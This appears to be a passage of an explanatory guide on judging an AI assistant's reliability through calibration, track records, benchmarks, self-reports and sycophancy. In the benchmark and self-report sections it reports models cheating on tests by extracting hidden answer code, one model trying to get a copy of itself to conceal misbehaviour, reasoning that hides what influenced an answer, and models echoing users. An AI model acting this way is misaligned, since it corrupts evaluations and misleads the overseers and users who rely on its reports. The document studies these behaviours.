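4. So there is a randomised way of forecasting that keeps the expected calibration error small against any weather. It uses past outcomes and requires no understanding of what causes rain.

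The randomness is essential because if Nature could predict each forecast, it could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, and every forecast would miss by at least 50 percentage points. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that, in models that follow Foster and Vohra, Nature may see everything the forecaster does except the random choices. The result also assumes that the forecaster makes a long run of forecasts, learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and knows that the test is about calibration.

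Other tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. They also describe ways around the theorem. Some simple tests would be extremely hard to cheat, because an ignorant forecaster would have to solve a problem that probably has no fast solution, such as factoring large numbers. Comparing forecasters also helps, because if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, some test can identify which one.

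A developer's claim that its system is well calibrated is not evidence that the system knows much about the subject. A lower Brier score than a rival's on the same questions is better evidence, because the score depends on resolution as well as calibration. Foster and Hart draw the same conclusion about identifying expertise.

### Earning credibility and spending it

An advisor may know the subject well and still not deserve trust. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also works out when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

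A simplified version with two rounds shows why it can be profitable. Suppose the freelancer consults a financial advisor about a £50 decision and later about a £5,000 one. Each time, she gains the amount at stake if she follows true advice, loses it if she follows false advice, and neither gains nor loses if she ignores the advice. After each round, she finds out whether the advice was true. The advisor may be honest, or may have opposed interests and gain whatever she loses.

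An opposed advisor who lies about the £50 gains £50, but the freelancer then discovers the lie and ignores the next piece of advice. One who tells the truth about the £50 gives up £50, then lies about the £5,000 and ends up £4,950 ahead. So an opposed advisor who expects her to follow the later advice does better by telling the truth at first. An honest advisor would also have told the truth about the £50, so if she thought there was a 60% chance that the advisor was honest, she should still think so after the good advice. Following the advice about the £5,000 is worth £1,000 to her on average, but there is a 40% chance that she will lose the whole £5,000.

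If she starts with only a 40% chance that the advisor is honest, she will ignore the later advice unless the earlier advice raises her trust. Her trust can rise only if some opposed advisors are caught lying early on. Suppose 40 of 100 advisors are honest and 60 are opposed, and 20 of the opposed ones lie about the £50. Of the 80 advisors who still have clean records, 40 are honest, so her trust rises to 50%, which is just enough for following the advice to break even.

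The argument assumes that the advisor gains from the user's loss, expects a bigger decision later and can tell which decision that is. It also assumes that honest advisors always tell the truth. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) drops the last assumption and finds that even an advisor who wants exactly what the user wants may lie. Suppose a client suspects that an advisor is trying to offload a risky investment. Recommending it will lower the advisor's reputation even if it goes on to do well. An honest advisor who wants the client to listen in future may therefore advise against a good investment now. If reputation matters enough to the advisor, the client learns nothing from the advice. An advisor whose record looks free of bias may therefore have given less accurate advice to keep it that way.

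The obvious defence is to start with small decisions and work up. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study a similar situation, except that the person who may be biased is the one who receives the advice and acts on it. They find that when stakes start small and grow, a biased person has a reason to behave well early on, because most of what they stand to gain is still to come. That good behaviour partly hides their bias. By the same reasoning, a user who raises the stakes gradually will lose less if an advisor turns out early on to have opposing interests, but cannot be sure of the advisor when the largest decision arrives.

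If an AI's owner earns a commission on certain recommendations, or the AI itself has come to pursue something its users don't want, its behaviour may depend on the stakes, so their size should help define the reference class. A hundred good answers to £50 questions are then weak evidence about a £5,000 one. This doesn't apply to an AI that simply makes mistakes.

### What published scores depend on

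Few users will collect 300 checked answers. Most depend on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers and independent groups use to test AI systems. The right answers to a benchmark's tasks are already known, but a system's score depends on choices that the headline figure doesn't show.

One such choice is how to count cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its "time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a person would take to do tasks that the AI can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how those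 attempts are scored.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Someone who wants to hand over a task and have it done as instructed should count cheating as failure, but those attempts don't show what the model could have done without cheating. METR relied instead on other evidence, including the long-term trend in AI and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.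 OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The rate of cheating is useful in itself as a record of how the model behaves when a shortcut is available. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect that rate, so it may differ in ordinary use.

Scores also depend on the "harness", the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games using two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. Those two results came at different levels of reasoning effort.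 With both set to maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports mixed the two up by comparing Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

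OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra appeared. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses both settings, so the higher score may be more relevant to ChatGPT users. Neither score is much help in predicting how well the model answers tax questions, because puzzle games are a poor reference class for them.

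Mistakes in the test also distort scores. If the answer key to a 50-question test is wrong on three questions, a perfect system will score 47. A system that scores 49 must have given wrong answers that matched mistakes in the key, perhaps because it had seen the test before. Such mistakes matter most near the top, where a few questions separate the best systems.

A track record also describes a particular version of a system. After an update, the freelancer's 47 out of 50 comes from an AI that is similar, but not identical, to the one she is now using. She could give that record less weight, though how much less is a matter of judgement. If she treated the 50 answers as 10 with the same success rate, for example, the expected hit rate would be 10.4/12, or 0.87, and new answers would change it faster. More directly, she could keep a set of questions with known answers and ask them again after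 each update. Getting 20 out of 20 right would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 15%, but a sudden run of mistakes would be obvious at once. OpenAI's results suggest that a change of settings can matter as much as a change of model, and a user may not hear about either.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR does not claim that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. But if a model did behave better under test, its published record would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere, much as an opposed advisor's record on small decisions does. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might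 have learned to avoid detection. A user's own log of ordinary questions is much smaller than a benchmark, but a model has less reason to treat them as a test.

### After the system gets something wrong

A user will eventually see the AI make a mistake, and the longer the record she has of its answers, the less that mistake should lower her trust. The freelancer has seen the AI get 47 of 50 answers right, so one more wrong answer lowers its expected hit rate from 48/52 to 48/53, or from about 0.92 to 0.91. If she had seen only five answers, all correct, the same mistake would lower it from 0.86 to 0.75.

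People often overreact to an algorithm's errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. It was reasonable for them to think less of the algorithm after an error, but not to choose a forecaster who made bigger errors.

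Confident mistakes seem to be especially damaging. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. A few answers with misleading confidence reduced both their trust and their winnings, and trust recovered very slowly.

Some of that slowness may be justified. Suppose the freelancer thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is overconfident, so that it is right only 80% of the time when it says it is 99% sure, and a 90% chance that its 99% is accurate. A wrong answer at 99% is 20 times as likely if the AI is overconfident, so a single one raises her 10% to about 69%. Each correct answer at 99% then lowers that figure only slightly, because an overconfident AI would get most of them right too, and it takes about 14 in a row to bring her back to 10%. She has good reason to stop taking the AI's stated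 confidence at face value, but much less reason to think that its answers have become worse.

Both experiments predate the current generation of AI systems, and there is little newer evidence on what people do after a system makes an error. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a qualitative review, finds that most studies measured people's attitudes, while fewer measured whether people changed how much they relied on a system after its performance got worse. In the studies it covers, people who reported less trust did not consistently rely on the system less, so a user may lose trust in an AI and still accept its answers as before.

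One way to avoid that is to work out how much a mistake should change what you do. For the freelancer, who had found 47 of 50 answers correct, one more wrong answer raises the expected error rate from 4/52 to 5/53. Checking the answer to a £200 question is now worth about £15 instead of £12. At £30 an hour, she should be willing to spend up to 30 minutes on the check, up from 25.

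## Reading what a system says about itself

The freelancer can use a track record to estimate how often her AI assistant is right about a kind of question, but not to tell whether the answer in front of her is wrong. The assistant's reply often includes other information that might help, such as a statement that it is 95% sure, an explanation of how it reached the answer, or a note that it couldn't open the receipt she attached. These statements a system makes about itself are called self-reports, and a language model can produce them whether or not they are true.

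### Would it have said something else?

A system's report about itself is informative only if the system would have said something else had the facts been different. Suppose an assistant ends every answer with "I can make mistakes." The sentence is true, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers choose which answers to check.

A likelihood ratio measures how strong a report is as evidence about a claim. It is the chance of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the report should change the user's mind. The odds of the claim after the report are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

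Suppose the freelancer has asked her assistant for its confidence in 200 answers, and her accountant has checked them all.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78 | 22 | 78% |
| 70% | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| All answers | 130 | 70 | 65% |

The assistant said "95% sure" for 78 of its 130 right answers (60%) and 22 of its 70 wrong ones (31%). The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.31, or about 1.9. Before she hears the assistant's confidence, the odds that an answer is right are 130 to 70, or about 1.9 to 1. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance that the answer is right.

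If a system is right 78% of the time when it says it is "95% sure", a reader should treat "95% sure" as 78%. When a wrong answer would cost £200, this raises the value of a check that catches 80% of errors from £8 to about £35.

The correction has the same limits as any other track record. With 100 answers in the group, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 85%, and it may differ for other kinds of questions.

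### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |share rightₖ − average confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. The freelancer's assistant has gaps of 0.17 and 0.18 in two groups of equal size, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.175. Its stated confidence is off by 17.5 percentage points on average.

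A system can get a perfect ECE of 0 by always stating the base rate, as Anna did. Many studies therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The freelancer's assistant scores 0.64.

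### Four ways to get a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. There are four common ways to get a measure of confidence from the model.

- Ask for a number. The model writes "95%" in the same way that it writes everything else.
- Use the token probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, this is simply the probability the model gave to "B". For longer answers, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use a kind of average called the geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 score about 0.71. A true answer can score badly if there were several good ways to word it.
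- Ask whether the answer is true. Researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, then read off the probability it gives to "true" as the next token. If "true" gets 0.6 and "false" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This method is known as P(True).
- Ask the same question several times. If four answers out of five agree, the confidence is 0.8.

Anyone with a chatbot can ask for a number or repeat a question, but the other two methods require access to probabilities that chatbots don't usually display. A number is also easier to check against a record than a word such as "probably". Yeh and colleagues note that different readers take the same word to mean different probabilities.

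### Confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer can depend on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. They showed each model a multiple-choice question with an answer filled in and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other.

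The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 when the models gave a percentage, and 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The question and answer were the same in both cases, so the extra confidence was not evidence that the answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of about 8, 11 and 22 points.

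The models' confidence was also too high overall. Each question had four options and only one could be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's own before asking how confident the model is in it. A user could do this by pasting the answer into a new conversation. The models they tested became less confident, although a sycophantic model might be expected to become more confident in an answer that seems to be the user's. This made the models better calibrated, but so would lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence scores. It is less clear whether the method helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

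### Where the studies disagree

Two other studies compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers. In September, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and dropped one because its answer was disputed. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight models judge whether students' science answers from three large sets met a marking requirement.

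| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, DeepSeek Flash | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Grading, three smaller models | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.56–0.58 |
| Grading, four larger models | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.54–0.56 |

In both studies, asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave better calibration than repeating the question, and it took less computation. Repeating a question exposes an error only if the model's answer varies. Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times, and all three new answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. In the grading study, nearly 90% of the sets of five judgements were unanimous, but the models were right only about 70% to 78% of the time.

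Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly in the trivia study, but only slightly better than chance in the grading study. The studies used different models and different tasks, so we can't tell which accounts for the gap. Perhaps a model can more easily detect that it doesn't know a fact than that it has misjudged a student's answer. The trivia result also depends on only nine errors, so a single wrong answer given top confidence could have lowered DeepSeek's AUC by as much as 0.11.

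Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results conflict with both other studies in another way. When their models gave a percentage in an ordinary chat format, the ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71, and P(True) did better for every model. But they asked for confidence in all four options, three of which were wrong, while the other two studies asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A model that gives high confidence to any answer it is shown scores much worse on their test.

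The wording of the request also affects the confidence a system reports. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked again how confident the system was, either in different words or by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The reported confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A user who keeps a log should therefore ask in the same words every time.

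An 80% threshold may not filter out much. In the grading study, 86% of the scores from stated confidence and token probabilities were above 0.8. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also calculated that a teacher relying on the larger models' stated confidence could leave 4%, 17% or 31% of answers to the AI, depending on the set of answers, while keeping errors to 10%.

Deciding whether a purchase is deductible means applying a rule to a case, so the freelancer's questions are probably more like grading than trivia. She shouldn't assume that her assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones as well as it did in the trivia test.

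### What readers take from an answer

Most people never ask an AI system for a numerical estimate of its confidence. They judge how sure it is from the way it writes, and they aren't very good at it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

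The researchers compared people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right with the models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities or P(True). Internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information in the models' internal confidence. People were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the answers were right.

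In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how confident they sounded. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". But the long explanations didn't help them judge which answers were right. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to count as an effect. Length was not evidence of accuracy because the models could explain a wrong answer at length as easily as a right one.

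The researchers then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to estimate what would have happened if every response had done so. People's estimates became better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

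People can do better when they have a chance of solving the problem themselves. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and a simulated AI's advice. The participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched whether it was right, and by only 2 points when it didn't.

### Reports about reasons

If a user asks an AI why it gave an answer, the explanation may leave out what actually influenced it. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, seem to offer a way around this. Researchers test whether the written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint:

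1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to that option, they look for any mention of the hint in its reasoning.

In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. The share was only 54% for hints that tested sycophancy, the kind most relevant to someone who has revealed which answer they hope for.

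These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in the reasoning in about 88% of cases, but in the final answer in only about 29%. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. Some of the difference could also arise because a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

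An answer's failure to mention an influence is only weak evidence that the influence was absent. Suppose a user mentions that he would like to claim his new laptop as a business expense, and the assistant agrees that he can. He thinks there is a 50% chance that his remark swayed the answer. If it did, Young's figure implies a 71% chance that the answer won't mention the remark. If it didn't, assume the answer certainly won't mention it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.71, so finding no mention should lower his suspicion only from 50% to about 42%. He would learn more by asking again in a new conversation without revealing what he wants.

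*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, and that argument could then change the answer. The omission still matters to the user with the laptop, because he wants to know whether the assistant would have said the same to someone who hoped for the opposite answer.

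*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought. The sentence contained an instruction to leave something out, such as Einstein's name, and a reason for doing so. Some reasons were mild and others were outrageous, such as a hatred of humans. The inserted reasoning changed what the models wrote, but the models didn't disclose its influence.

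### Reports about inner states

A model's claims about its own internal state are harder to check, because researchers usually don't know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, got around this by creating the state. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity when it was asked about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

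His criteria for introspection include the test at the start of this section, which he calls "grounding". It requires that the description would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that accurately describes itself as a language model may be repeating what it learned in training, without having examined anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, using the best settings Lindsey found. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later ran similar tests on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a "no", which is the probability that the model denies an injection when there is one, divided by the probability that it denies one when there isn't.

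| Model | Detects a real injection | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 | 0.8 |
| Gemma, chat version | 11% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Gemma, with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 7% | 0.4 |
| Gemma, before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42% | About 1 |

When Opus 4.1 says "yes", that is good evidence of an injection. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%, so a "yes" is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A "no" is only weak evidence against an injection, because the model missed most of them. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection, so its answers were no evidence either way.

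*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that models can detect more than they normally report, since removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests made it report far more of the injections. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. When a chatbot says it notices nothing unusual, it may be repeating a denial it learned in training.

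Even a correct report can contain invented details. Opus 4.1 sometimes added that an injected thought felt "overly intense", which Lindsey had no way to verify. He also warns that it is unclear how the results apply outside this artificial set-up. The results don't show that a model can tell a user why it recommended one mortgage over another.

### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to report its own faults. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. The researchers rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, so a model could admit to a shortcut without lowering its task score. According to the same paper, the confessions had "low false negative rates", meaning that the models usually confessed when they misbehaved.

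That isn't enough to show how far to believe a confession, since a model that confessed after every answer would never miss a fault. Suppose a model takes an improper shortcut in 10 of every 100 tasks, confesses to 95% of those shortcuts, and confesses falsely in 5% of the other tasks. In 100 tasks, it would make about 9.5 true confessions and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of its confessions would be false. Its silence would be much more reliable, because fewer than 1% of the tasks without a confession would involve a shortcut. With injected thoughts, however, Opus 4.1's reports were more reliable than its silence.

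*Split Personality Training* raises the concern that training the same model both to do tasks and to confess could make it worse at the tasks. It instead puts the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

An assistant that admits its failures may also stop doing so after an update, because developers often improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (September 2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under this training. The study looked at one controlled kind of reporting and makes no claim about how common the problem is in products people use. The freelancer can test whether her assistant still admits failures by attaching one receipt that it can't open and one that it can, and seeing whether it reports a problem with only the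 first.

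## Combining the advice with one's own judgement

A user who knows roughly how often an AI is right still has to combine its answer with what they already thought. Suppose the freelancer is 60% sure that she can deduct a train ticket. On questions like this, her assistant gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. She asks without mentioning her own view, and it answers that she can't.

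As with stated confidence, she can multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, a method known as Bayes' rule:

1. Before she asks, the odds that the ticket is deductible are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1.
2. The assistant had a 20% chance of answering "no" if the ticket is deductible and an 80% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.
3. The new odds are 1.5 × 1/4, or 0.375 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.27.

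If the assistant had answered "yes", the likelihood ratio would have been 4, the odds 6 to 1, and her credence about 0.86. She ends up agreeing with the assistant either way, because it is more reliable than she is on this question. If she had started with a credence of 0.9 that the ticket was deductible, a "no" would have lowered it to about 0.69, and she would still think the ticket was deductible.

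The calculation assumes that the assistant's answer is independent of hers, meaning that once the true answer is known, her answer gives no further clue to the assistant's. This assumption fails if both learned the rule from the same mistaken web page, or if she has revealed her view to the assistant and it tends to agree with users.

### When the advisor has heard the user's view

Now suppose she tells the assistant that she thinks the ticket is deductible and asks whether she is right. Half the time the assistant repeats her view, and the other half it judges independently, with the same 80% accuracy as before. The chance that it agrees is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio of agreement is now 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so her credence rises only to about 0.69.

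The assistant's disagreement is still just as strong as evidence, because it disagrees only when it has judged for itself. The chance of a "no" is 0.1 if she is right and 0.4 if she is wrong, so the ratio is still 1/4.

| How often the assistant echoes her | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Credence after agreement | Credence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 25% of the time | 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
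| 50% of the time | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 75% of the time | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Always | 1 | 0.60 | Never happens |

An ordinary track record would not reveal this problem. Suppose a user is right on 60% of such questions, and the assistant echoes her half the time and is right 80% of the time otherwise. The assistant is then right on 70% of the questions overall. If she treated it as an independent advisor with 70% accuracy, her confidence in her own view would be 78% when it agreed and 39% when it disagreed. Both figures are too high. If she keeps her view to herself, her chance of ending up with the right answer rises from 70% to 80%.

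Real AI systems echo their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with three sets of instructions that made it more or less agreeable. On a benchmark in which the user states an opinion first, the model agreed 71.7% of the time with no special instructions, 54.8% when told to put accuracy first, and 89.5% when told to put agreement first. If the accuracy-first version was judging independently, the ordinary version was echoing the user about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough because the accuracy-first version may also have echoed users a little.

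The gap was wider when a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But giving way is sometimes appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where a model abandons a right answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, where it abandons a wrong one.

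How often an AI echoes its user varies from system to system. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small, older open-weight models on questions they reliably answered correctly. When a user pushed back without giving a reason, Gemma-2-9B abandoned 0.8% of those answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 38.6%.

A user can estimate how often their own assistant echoes them by asking each question in two new conversations, claiming to believe "yes" in one and "no" in the other. If the assistant's independent judgement would be the same both times, it can agree with both claims only by echoing one of them, so the share of questions on which it agrees with both is the estimate. Naveed and Fain used a similar test, giving the model the same moral conflict from each person's side and counting how often it supported both.

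### Judging an advisor by how often it agrees

People tend to like an assistant that agrees with them. In Naveed and Fain's two user studies, each person used one of four versions of a model. In the first study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. In the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

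The version participants used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final emails. But people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence in their opinions than people who used the ordinary one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so a modest effect on opinions could have gone unnoticed.

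*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people were less willing to take steps to repair a conflict after discussing it with a sycophantic AI. They also trusted that AI more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

How often an advisor agrees with a user is a reasonable sign of the advisor's accuracy when their errors are independent. If the user is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). As long as the user does better than chance, a more accurate advisor agrees more often. For example, a user who is right 75% of the time would agree with an independent advisor on 65% of questions if the advisor is right 80% of the time, and on 75% if it is always right. But if the 80% advisor repeated the user's answer half the time, they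 would agree on 82.5% of questions, and a user judging by agreement would rate it above the perfect advisor.

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) tested what people do when an advisor's accuracy differs from how often the advisor agrees with them. In one experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard a virtual advisor's opinion, and then gave a final answer. There were four advisors, one for each combination of accuracy (about 80% or 60%) and agreement with the participant (about 80% or 60%). Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others got no feedback on individual answers.

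People who got feedback trusted the accurate advisors more, and agreement had a smaller effect. Without feedback, people's trust ratings depended on agreement and not detectably on accuracy. One inaccurate but agreeable advisor agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made people less confident. Yet people without feedback trusted agreeable advisors like this one more than accurate advisors who often disagreed.

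People's behavior was somewhat better than their self-reports. Even without feedback, accurate advisors influenced their final answers more than inaccurate ones did, though agreement had a larger effect. This was a small experiment on a visual task, with human voices as advisors, and it predates today's chatbots. But many questions that people ask chatbots never produce feedback either, so agreement is one of the few signs of quality a user can see.

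### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Bayes' rule counts the user's own view, since the freelancer's 60% is one of the inputs. Some philosophers think that view should not count when the advisor is a genuine authority. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief is a reason that replaces one's other reasons for or against the claim, a view known as preemption. Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, which treats an expert's testimony as evidence to weigh with the rest.

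The best-known argument for preemption adapts one that Joseph Raz made about authority in general. Suppose an advisor is right more often than the user, and the user gives its opinion extra weight but doesn't always follow it. The user then makes mistakes as often as the advisor when they side with it, and more often when they overrule it. Raz concludes that the user can match the advisor's record only by deferring every time.

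Suppose the freelancer is right on 75 of 100 questions and her assistant on 80, with independent errors. Then both are right on 60, only the assistant on 20, only the freelancer on 15, and neither on 5. If she has no way to tell the 35 disagreements apart, overruling the assistant on any of them will, on average, lose more correct answers than it gains. The argument is therefore right about which answer she should choose.

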